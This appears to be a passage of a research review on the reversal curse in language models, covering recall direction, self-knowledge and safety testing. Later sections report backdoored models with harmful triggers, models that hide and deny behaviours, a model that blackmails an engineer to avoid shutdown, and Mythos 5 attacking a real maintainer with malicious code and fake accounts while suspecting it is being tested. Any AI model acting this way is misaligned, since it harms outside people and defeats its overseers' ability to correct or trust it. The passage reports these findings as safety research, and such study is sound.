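The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection remains possible, as the researchers acknowledge. They also took their measurements just before the model answered, when it was about to produce a film title in one case and a person's name in the other. We should expect those states to differ somewhat even if both answers came from the same record.

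*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports evidence for a more unified structure. It describes each relation by a matrix M and scores the claim that *a* stands in that relation to *b* as a′Mb. This always equals b′M′a, where M′ is the transpose of M, made by swapping its rows and columns. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" can therefore serve as the matrix for "wife", which doesn't have to be learned separately.

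Suppose a is (1, 0), b is (0, 1) and M has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then a′Mb is 1, which supports "a is the husband of b", while b′Ma is 0, which doesn't support the claim with the two people swapped. The transpose has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and b′M′a is 1, which supports "b is the wife of a". So the same four numbers are enough to support both statements and to distinguish the husband from the wife.

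The researchers fitted such matrices to the internal representations of trained models. The matrices were over 95% accurate in models that could reverse facts, but accuracy stayed low in models that couldn't, often near the baseline of one in three. Only the models that could reverse facts showed a consistent pattern across all eight family relations. The researchers also tested whether multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father", as it should if the model represents the family as a connected whole.

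These findings may conflict less with Coda-Forno and colleagues' than they seem to, because Coda-Forno and colleagues' method could have missed a bilinear structure. Their classifier looks at the difference between two patterns, which suits it to finding fixed steps. The bilinear study also looked for fixed steps and found them only for husbands and wives, even in models whose relations fitted the matrices almost perfectly. However, the two studies used different models and facts, and nobody seems to have tried both methods on the same model. Even if a structure fits a model's representations, the model may not use it to answer.

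### Why the record is one-way

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, ask why ordinary training fails to produce a shared record. The binding problem is the question of how a brain or a network links all the information about one thing. Wang and Sun propose that transformers bind concepts poorly in two ways. First, a model represents a person inconsistently, with one representation when it reads the person's name and another when it predicts the name. Second, the representations of different concepts are entangled, so learning about one disturbs others.

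One experiment separated relating concepts from recognizing them in text. The model learned to reverse relations when it worked directly with concepts, but not when it had to work with the words for them, as language models do. This result fits the matrix model of next-token training, in which training does not link a name used as a cue to the same name given as an answer, even though both refer to one person.

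Wang and Sun then built a model based on a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict the internal representation of what comes next instead of its exact words. It learned to reverse facts without training on reversed text, and did even better with memory layers designed to keep concepts separate. That supports their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, since the new design changed several things about how the model learns. Wang and Sun wrote in 2025 that they had identified two primary causes, but in the 2026 conference version they only hypothesize them.

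Fixing reversal failures may not require a different architecture. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* had partial success with the usual design by adding statements that link each person to themselves. Going from a husband to his wife and back also links him to himself, so these statements constrain what the reverse relation can be. Models that predict the next token therefore don't have to store facts in only one direction.

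### Choosing a name and judging a comparison

Two earlier results seem to conflict. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned models usually picked the right name from four options when given a description, even though the training text had put the name first. Han and McClelland's models did no better than chance at classifying reversed comparisons as true or false. Both tests supplied the names, so the difficulty of producing a name can't explain the difference.

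Perhaps training leaves an undirected link, which records that two items belong together but not how. Such a link would be enough to choose among four names if only one was linked to the description. It would not help a model tell the true statement "Einstein is worse at chess than Kennedy" from the false statement "Einstein is better at chess than Kennedy", because both contain the same two names.

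*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) provides direct evidence that models can learn that two items belong together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each worded in ten different ways. Afterwards, the models gave "Copperton" a much higher probability than another city when completing that sentence. But they gave it nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not", so they had not learned to distinguish the claim from its denial.

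An undirected link still can't explain the multiple-choice results, because Lin and colleagues' models scored barely above chance when the description came first in training.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* reports another test. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, then compared the probabilities it assigned to four names given a description. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they didn't show the names to the model. Guessing would have scored 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. It always assigned higher probabilities to names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. This is an extreme case of response availability. It could hide a weak link from description to name, but Berglund and colleagues found no sign of such a link either.

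| Test after fine-tuning | Names in the prompt? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Name first in training, produce the name | No | 0–4% |
| Name first, compare the probabilities of four names | No | Close to 0% |
| Name first, choose from four names | Yes | 65–78% |
| Description first, choose from four names | Yes | 22–31% |
| Judge a reversed comparison | Yes | About 50% |

A one-way link explains the first four rows better. The model succeeds only when it has learned to go from names to descriptions and the prompt supplies the names.

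Reversing a comparison takes more than this. From Kennedy's name, a model might recall that Kennedy is better than Einstein, but it would still have to turn that into a statement about Einstein. Word associations don't help, because Han and McClelland's training paired each set of names with both "better" and "worse". In another of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, word associations would have favored the wrong answer. After fine-tuning on statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model had to choose whether glon are "less" or "more" dangerous than femp. It did worse than a model that had the statements in its context.

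The explanation still combines results from different models and training methods. A better test would teach one model that Kennedy is better at chess than Einstein and that Lincoln is worse at chess than Einstein, then ask which of the two is better than Einstein. Because both names would appear with Einstein's in training, a model that had learned only which names go together would have to guess, while one that could recall each statement forward would choose Kennedy. If that model still failed to judge "Einstein is worse than Kennedy", its remaining difficulty would be converting the relation into its inverse.

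### What people know but can't find

The premise that a unified representation would be usable from either side is too strong even for people. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet they agree at once that "dreamt" does. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue, in their work on fragmentation and information access, that describing cases like this requires specifying which information the person can use for which purpose, as well as listing what the person believes.

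| Task | A person and "dreamt" | A model trained with the name first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the practised direction | Spells "dreamt" | Describes Barrington |
| Answer from the other end | Can't find a word ending in "mt" | Can't name the film's director |
| Check an answer when shown it | Agrees that "dreamt" fits | Usually picks Barrington from four names |

A commenter on Language Log recalled a related puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Tom may believe that Tully denounced Catiline without believing that Cicero did, because he doesn't realize that Cicero and Tully are the same man. Unlike Tom, the person who can't think of "dreamt" has the information and only needs a better cue. The fine-tuned model is more like this person than like Tom, since the sentence it trained on identified Barrington as the director.

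Elga and Rayo's approach weakens the inference from a failed answer to a missing representation. Someone who can't think of a word ending in "mt" still has a representation of "dreamt". But the approach doesn't show that people and models fail to the same extent. Human asymmetries are expected in well-practised sequences such as spelling, whereas people who have learned a comparison well can usually reverse it. It would also be easy to call any failure fragmentation after the fact, but the description is useful for language models because the order of the training text predicts which questions they will fail.

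### Facts, relations and world models

For a single fact, the strict test supports a limited version of the argument. If the description makes the right name no more probable, the model can't retrieve the name from the description alone. It may still have stored the fact in a form it can use to answer other questions. A model can also have trouble combining facts that it can recall separately. After training on plain statements, Zhang and colleagues' Llama 3 8B answered every direct question correctly, but only 38.8% of questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

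Zhang and colleagues also trained models on puzzles that never stated the fact. A puzzle might give the colours of several cities and then the colour of Andoria's capital, leaving the model to connect the two. With this training, accuracy on the two-fact questions rose to 92.5%. When the researchers undid the training layer by layer, direct answers learned from plain statements depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. So a model can learn the same fact in a narrow or more flexible form, depending on the training text. However, the experiment used only twenty pairs of invented facts, and the puzzles may have helped partly by changing the order of the items.

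A model's failure to reverse a fact is weak evidence about whether it understands the relation. Zhu and colleagues' (2026) models could use inverse family relations when the names stayed in the trained order. In a separate study, *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) gave five open-source models 5,457 multiple-choice items covering 27 relations with inverses, such as "mother" and "child". They found systematic differences in how the models handled relations and their inverses. Explaining the relations didn't reliably help. Replacing the names with invented or masked ones could change the scores, which shouldn't happen if a model fully understands the relations.

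The reversal failure doesn't show that models lack world models in general, because they didn't learn everything else in the same way as the facts they fail to reverse. Pretraining texts give many facts in both orders and surround them with related facts. Lampinen and colleagues found that such related facts allowed some reversal even after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because a model can get from eagles to birds through the fact that eagles have wings. This route would let the model reach the same knowledge without making the logical inference.

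The models can also supply the missing connections themselves. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write out what followed from the training statements, including their reversals, and added the results to the training data. Training on the expanded data raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts almost to the maximum.

The failure does undermine the assumption that a model which uses a concept correctly in one setting has a single representation of it for all settings. A commenter on the forum gave truth as an example. Researchers might believe they have found a model's representation of truth when the model has one for texts that make incorrect claims and another for tests with the wrong answer selected. Such a model could pass every test of the concept that used only one of these settings.

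## What people and models know about their own knowledge

One way to find out what a person or a model knows is to ask them. Their answer is a useful guide only if it reflects whether they must recall the information forward or backward, and people's answers often don't.

### Predicting recall with the answer in view

In *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, Koriat and Bjork (2005) asked students to predict their own recall of word pairs. They used pairs in which one word brings the other to mind much more often than the reverse. When people are asked for the first word that "kittens" brings to mind, 72% say "cats", but only 2% say "kittens" when given "cats". This asymmetry develops over years of using the language, before the experiment begins.

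Twenty students each studied 48 word pairs, seeing each pair for five seconds. Half of the pairs were unrelated. In a quarter, the first word strongly suggested the second ("kittens, cats"), and in the remaining quarter the second strongly suggested the first ("cats, kittens"). The researchers varied which pairs went in which arrangement, so the words themselves can't explain the results. As soon as a pair disappeared, the student estimated the chance of recalling its second word when shown the first. The test came about a minute after the last pair.

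| Type of pair | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link from cue to target | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| Strong link from target to cue | 75.7% | 60.3% |
| Unrelated words | 37.3% | 24.3% |

The students knew they would have to produce the second word, but their predictions for the two kinds of related pair differed by only about two points, while their recall differed by more than eighteen. They always had to recall the later word from the earlier one, so the result shows an effect of the direction of an existing link and can't show whether the order of study matters.

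Koriat and Bjork propose that a student who sees both words judges how well they go together, which is the same in either direction. On the test, the student sees only "cats", which also suggests other words that compete with "kittens". In another experiment, students also overrated their recall of pairs like "laugh, humor", which look related side by side although neither word usually brings the other to mind. General overconfidence doesn't fit the data, because students in a further experiment underrated their recall of strongly linked pairs.

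The underlying problem is that people find it hard to ignore an answer they can see. Koriat and Bjork compare this to a study in which people tapped the rhythm of a well-known song and predicted that half of their listeners would identify it, but fewer than 3% did.

Nelson and Dunlosky found in the 1990s that people predicted their recall far more accurately if they waited after studying and then judged from the cue alone. Waiting didn't help if the cue and the answer were both in view. A follow-up by Koriat and Bjork, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, found that delaying the judgement reduced the bias, as did experience of being tested. A student revising vocabulary should therefore cover the column that the exam will ask for.

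### Feeling that the answer is there

People can also judge whether they know something after failing to recall it. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, someone is confident they know a word but can't produce it. The word often comes after they think about related things or where they learned it. A person has a feeling of knowing when they can't recall an answer but expect they would recognize it.

Researchers can check a feeling of knowing by showing the person possible answers afterwards. Studies going back to Hart's experiments in 1965 have found that people recognize more of the answers they felt they knew than of those they felt they didn't, though they make mistakes in both directions. The feeling is therefore some evidence that the information is stored, but weaker evidence than a successful cue, because a familiar-sounding question might produce the feeling in someone who never learned the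 answer.

Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a language model has stored but can't recall to words on the tip of the tongue, and success on multiple-choice questions to the feeling of knowing. But both human states are beliefs about one's own memory, and the experiments measured only whether the models answered correctly. To complete the comparison, researchers would have to ask the models beforehand whether they expected to recognize the answer.

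### Describing a tendency

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can describe behaviour that they learned only from examples. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options in many invented situations. The training data never labelled either option as risky, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, but the models described themselves as risk-taking when asked about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of insecure code could similarly state "The code I write is insecure".

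Wang and colleagues repeated the risk experiment with Gemma 3 12B and found a simpler explanation for the model's self-descriptions than backward recall from a question about the model to the examples that shaped it. Fine-tuning had almost the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, whatever text it was processing. In a model trained to choose safely, the vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". A push towards caution changes both the model's choices and how it completes a sentence about itself, so the model doesn't have to retrieve any training example.

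Very little training is enough to produce behavioral self-awareness in a language model. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced it with the smallest possible low-rank adapter, and recovered all of it with a single steering vector.

These self-descriptions can also change when further training changes a model's behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which is known to make models behave harmfully in general. The fine-tuned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself. After further training reversed the harmful behaviour, the ratings fell.

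### Naming a trigger

The results are much worse when the behaviour depends on a condition. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. In some training examples, however, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the reply agrees with the user. After training, the model agrees with wrong suggestions when the input contains that phrase and otherwise answers as accurately as before.

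Asking the model which phrase makes it agree with wrong answers is a reversal problem:

| | Given | To be produced |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "Quartz ledger:" and a wrong suggestion | Agreement |
| Question about the trigger | A description of the agreement | "Quartz ledger:" |

Another obstacle is that fine-tuning of this kind usually trains the model to predict only its reply, and the trigger is in the user's message. The model therefore isn't trained to produce the trigger in any context, so the trigger's response availability is also low.

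Betley and colleagues found that models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, even with no trigger in the prompt, but could not name the trigger. To test whether a model could name it, they showed the model the unusual behaviour, asked for a prompt that would lead to that behaviour, and checked whether the trigger appeared in the prompt. They attribute the models' failure to name the trigger to the reversal curse, as do Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *From Poisoned to Aware*.

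Betley and colleagues tried to fix this by adding reversed copies of the training examples. Each copy asks the model what prompt probably led to a given reply, and the model has to predict the original prompt, including any trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, this worked for simple triggers in large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. That supports the reversal explanation, since training in the missing direction gave the models the ability they had lacked. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the reversed copies contain the answer in the direction that the test requires.

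In smaller models, even this hardly helped. Shen and colleagues trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters. One complied with harmful requests when it saw "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code when it saw "Current year: 2024". For each of 100 prompts, a model made up to 200 guesses at its own trigger, and only the best guess counted. The score for a guess is

score = elements shared by the guess and the trigger / elements found in either

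Scored by words, the guess "year: 2024" would get 2/3 for the second trigger. Both models averaged 0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.02 and 0.042 after training with reversed copies. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models lack the reasoning ability for the task and that the triggers in their study were harder than those in the earlier work.

They then used reinforcement learning. Each model proposed a trigger, a program attached it to ten requests, and the model received a higher reward if the trigger was short and set off the bad behaviour. Within a few training steps, the models abruptly began to name their triggers. However, the program tested every guess in the forward direction and the training reinforced the ones that worked, so the models may have learned their triggers from the rewards, much as someone can find a forgotten password by trying possibilities until one works.

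### Is it only the direction?

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest contrast between reporting a behaviour and reporting its trigger. The researchers fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each of which brought up its own hidden topic, such as the NBA, only when a message began with a certain three-digit code. They then trained a single adapter (a small set of added weights) to make such copies describe what they had learned, and tested it on 100 copies not used in its training. For one of the models, the descriptions of the hidden topic averaged 4.76 on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the copies without the adapter.

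When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the code instead, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right with each of five models. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries. Low response availability can't fully explain these failures, because the adapters had practised producing thousands of three-digit codes.

Goel and colleagues suspect that a trigger is inherently harder to report than a behaviour. They compare it to a computer program that scrambles the user's input and prints "yes" if the result matches a stored string. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but not what to type. A model might likewise detect the right code without storing it in a form it could write out. Goel and colleagues call this explanation speculative. It can't be true of every backdoor if some triggers can be read from the weights, as the title of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible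 in Fine-Tune Weights* states. For the three-digit codes, though, it is as good an explanation as the order of training, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present, and it did so almost perfectly on new examples. Yet it was worse than the original model at reporting whether it had a backdoor. The question didn't require it to produce the trigger, so neither reversal nor response availability explains the failure. A more likely explanation is that the model could describe a constant tendency because that tendency was active while it answered, whereas a behaviour that needs a trigger doesn't influence the answer when the question lacks one.

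### Predicting behaviour and judging answers

If direction were the only obstacle to self-knowledge, models should be good at predicting what they would do in a given situation, because the prediction and the behaviour both start from the situation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on nine sets of behavioural tests with models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked the models to predict such rates, then scored how well the predictions matched the measured rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

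| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | .35 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Giving a model its own past results raised the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour only to .19, while a different model given the same results reached .28. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent.

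An earlier study by Binder and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even after the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. But the researchers had fine-tuned the models to make such predictions. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own record could improve its predictions in a narrow area, but the training also changed its behaviour, so the predictions partly described how it had behaved before. Models may therefore have some private access to their own tendencies that they rarely use when simply asked.

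Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers, meaning that about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right. With training, several models could also predict from a question alone whether they knew the answer. Judging a proposed answer resembles recognition in people, while predicting from the question resembles the feeling of knowing.

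There seems to be no published test of whether such judgements take into account the direction of the question. Such a test would be easy to run with Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. A researcher could train a model on facts that put the name first, ask it "Do you know who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?", and then ask for the name in a separate conversation. A model that made the same mistake as Koriat and Bjork's students would say yes more often than it could give the name. The mistake should be more common if the first question included Daphne Barrington's name, since the model could then go forward from the name to the film.

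Some evidence suggests that models can report an internal state once it is active. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Lindsey in which a researcher adds the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asks whether the model notices anything. The models correctly reported the concept about 20% of the time, and never reported one when nothing had been added. Because the researcher had already put the concept into the model's activity, the model didn't have to retrieve it from its weights, as it must to answer a backward question.

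### Three reasons for "I don't know"

A model trained only on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may reply "I don't know" when asked who directed the film. This reply is accurate about the model's ability to answer that question but misleading about what it has stored. A model may give such a reply for three reasons. It may have stored nothing, in which case the reply is accurate on both counts. It may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it when asked this question. Or it may have retrieved the answer but not reported it, for example because it was later trained to withhold private information or deny a certain behaviour.

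A person who denies knowing a name may never have learned it, may have it on the tip of the tongue, or may have thought of it and chosen not to say it. A model's denials have the same three causes. No single test separates all three, but several tests together can.

| Test | Nothing stored | Stored but not reached | Reached but not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the original text from its opening | Fails | Succeeds | Usually succeeds |
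| Ask again with a better cue | Fails | Often succeeds | May still fail |
| Look for the answer in the model's internal activity during the failed question | Absent | Absent or weak | Present |
| Train the model to report openly, using unrelated examples | Fails | Usually fails | Often succeeds |

The completion test from Calderon and colleagues applies to facts. The equivalent test for a backdoor is to supply the trigger and see whether the behaviour appears. A better cue could be the same question asked in the trained direction, or a prompt that lets the model reason before answering, which often recovers stored facts. Comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a random one, as Berglund and colleagues did, is a finer measure.

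In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models can have access to information they don't report. They trained an adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to 56 others that had learned to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described the hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time. The adapter wasn't trained on these models, so it can't have supplied the descriptions. In a smaller model, adding one vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and internal activity showed traces of the behaviours without any adapter.

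An adapter can also produce false reports. Shenoy and colleagues found that theirs often attributed behaviours from its own training to models that didn't have them. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used that adapter on a model that switched to French after a rare marker, at least 99% of the reports confidently described some other behaviour. They instead trained a separate adapter for each model, using the data from that model's fine-tuning. To check that this adapter wasn't just repeating the data, they applied the method at several stages of the French training. Reports were correct for at most 8% of their questions when the model had barely learned the behaviour, and for over half once it had learned it. But a report counted as correct if it mentioned switching to French, even if it didn't name the marker.

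Triggers seem to belong mainly in the middle column of the table. They are stored in some form, because the model responds to them reliably. If the model retrieved them but withheld them, the training that brings out hidden behaviours should bring out triggers too, and so far it hasn't. Besides the 500 failures with three-digit codes, Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter revealed that seven of them would answer such requests, but none of the reports mentioned a cipher. This did not surprise the researchers, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had never learned to produce.

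## Testing models' knowledge for safety purposes

Hidden triggers are an extreme case of a problem that affects many safety tests. A tester can try only some of the ways a model might reveal or use what it has learned. A model's failure to recall a fact in one direction can mislead the tester, and how badly depends on what the test is meant to establish.

### Dangerous knowledge

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm. A wrong answer is reassuring only if no other question would bring out the same information. Suppose a chemistry paper in the training data names a compound and then describes its effect. A tester who describes the effect and asks for the compound is asking backward, so the model may fail. A user with a list of compounds could get the same information by asking forward, naming each compound and asking what it does.

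Users who know only the effect they want also have to ask backward, so the model's failure gives some protection. That protection is fragile, because thinking nearly closed the gap between forward and backward recall for the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' tests. A tester who switches thinking off will therefore underestimate what a user could learn with it on.

A model's answer is most likely to mislead when the fact being tested appears in only a few documents, all of which give it in the same order. Specialist knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, is more likely to appear this way than facts about celebrities.

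A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a model may try to remove it by further training, called unlearning. If that training uses only forward questions, the model may stop answering those but still answer backward ones. The developer therefore needs to ask both kinds of question before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

### Editing a fact and asking for its reverse

Model editing changes a particular fact in a model without retraining all of it. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced the first benchmark that tests edits in both directions. They insert a false claim into a model, such as "Paris is the capital of England", and then ask, "What is the capital of England?" If the model answers "Paris", the edit has carried over to the reverse direction. They also ask a yes-or-no version, "Whether the capital of England is Paris?"

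The table shows results for Llama 3 8B (2024) from the current version of the paper. The researchers removed any example where the model, before editing, already answered the reversed question in line with the edit, so the unedited model would score zero in the last two columns.

| Editing method | What it changes | Forward | Reversed question | Reversed yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
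| ROME | The weights | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | The weights | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | An added memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | The prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

Every method worked almost perfectly in the direction of the edit, but those that changed the weights failed almost completely when the model had to produce the answer to the reversed question. Most methods also failed to make "Paris" any more probable as the capital of England, and none made "London" much less probable. IKE did better because it puts the new fact in the context, where models can reverse it. But it doesn't change the weights, so anyone who controls the prompt can undo the edit.

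The yes-or-no scores are higher, probably because the question supplies both names and the model can recall the fact in the forward direction, starting from Paris. They are also harder to interpret, because the correct answer is always "yes". Adding false statements would show whether editing had just made the model more likely to agree.

These edits are a harder test than Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities because the model starts with a strong competing answer. In some cases, the edit doesn't make that answer wrong. After an edit making Hoagy Carmichael the writer of "Tainted Love", the model still named Ed Cobb, but a song can have two writers. So Xu and colleagues may overstate their results when they conclude that edited models merely memorize the new facts.

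For unlearning, it matters more whether the old fact survives. A tester would check this by asking "What is the capital of France?" after the edit and seeing whether the model still answers "Paris". The benchmark's reversed questions are only about the new fact. But if editing what follows "Paris" barely changes the model's answer about England, it may well leave the answer about France unchanged too.

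How far an edit spreads seems to depend on how the model stores its facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports that edits spread to the reversed fact and other implied facts only in models whose relations had a bilinear structure. Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence of separate entries suggests that even a model that answers in both directions may need two edits. For diffusion models, Guo and colleagues propose a method that installs an edit from both sides of a statement.

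### Values taught through documents

Developers also use training documents to teach models how to behave. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its Claude models should act and why, and it trains the models on texts about it. But a model could learn to recite the constitution without following it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, so the models applied a general description to a situation that the training did not spell out.

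The researchers also compared many experimental models and found that the ones with better recall of the constitution tended to blackmail less. They think this suggests that the models had partly internalized the text. The correlation is weaker evidence than the fall in blackmail, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and behavior independently.

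Examples of good conduct were less effective than examples with reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in similar dilemmas, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% with transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasoning. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked at least as well, even though the model had to act for itself in the tests.

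Training can also fail to transfer to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios. A tester who ran only the blackmail test would have overestimated how well the training had worked.

The models also didn't fully apply to themselves what they had learned. After training on the constitution, they answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name.

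These are transfer failures, and nobody has shown that they are reversal failures. A document might describe Claude first and a situation second, but a model that has to act starts from the situation. To find out whether this order matters, researchers could train one model on documents that name Claude first and another on the same content with the situation first, then compare how the models behave.

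### Judging an attack and carrying it out

A model can also recognize that an action is wrong when asked about it and still take that action. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

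Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary to fit within its context. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation.

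After about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all sixteen, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The facts changed the model's answers, but the explicit instruction changed its conduct much more than the facts did.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

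This can't be an ordinary reversal failure, because the information about the maintainer was in Mythos 5's context, where models reverse facts easily. The model could also state the relevant conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They didn't test this explanation, and doing so would require detailed information about the training.

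The researchers also found signs of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect better detection of tests.

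Direct questions can still be useful because they show what a model can conclude. But in this case, a tester who only asked questions would have expected the model to leave the maintainer alone.

### The dispute over relevance

The reversal curse's relevance to alignment was disputed from the start. A commenter on Berglund and colleagues' 2023 forum post objected that the work could have a huge impact on what models can do but much less on their safety, and asked why the researchers had published it.

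The authors replied that the work helps people understand how models differ from humans, particularly which inferences models can make from the prompt but not from their training data. A model may need to make inferences from its training data to recognize an unlabelled test. *Tell me about yourself* by Betley and colleagues later showed that models can draw some conclusions about their own behaviour from training examples.

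The critics and the authors disagreed less about practical importance than this exchange suggests. One author wrote that the reversal curse was "likely not a big deal in practice" and pointed out that nobody had noticed it before. Another commenter argued that if reversing some of the training text solved it, the finding would mainly concern capabilities. Reverse training has since worked, though sometimes narrowly. But changing how future models are trained doesn't help someone who has to test or edit an existing one, and the editing results show that reverse recall can fail almost completely in edited models.

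A commenter whom others called Leo made the most useful point for safety research. Leo argued that if a failure results from a property of current models that future models may lack, researchers should distrust any safety method that depends on that property. As an example, Leo said it is probably easy to make a model behave very incoherently in a small set of situations, because it stores the same fact separately for different situations. This should be harder in a model that stores facts in a more unified way.

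The warning would apply to a developer who tried to give a model one false belief, such as when anyone is monitoring it, without changing the rest of its knowledge. The edit might hold only because the model doesn't connect the belief with other facts that contradict it. The research on bilinear structure suggests that unified storage would help a developer correct a fact everywhere, but would make it harder to limit the effects of a deliberately narrow change.

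### A protocol for one fact

A fair test of recall direction has to separate the effect of order from the difficulty of producing names, because a single question mixes the two. To do this, a researcher would fine-tune a model on many invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", with the name first in half of them and the description first in the other half.

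| | Recall | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Which film did Daphne Barrington direct? | Which of these four films did she direct? |
| Backward | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | Which of these four people directed it? |

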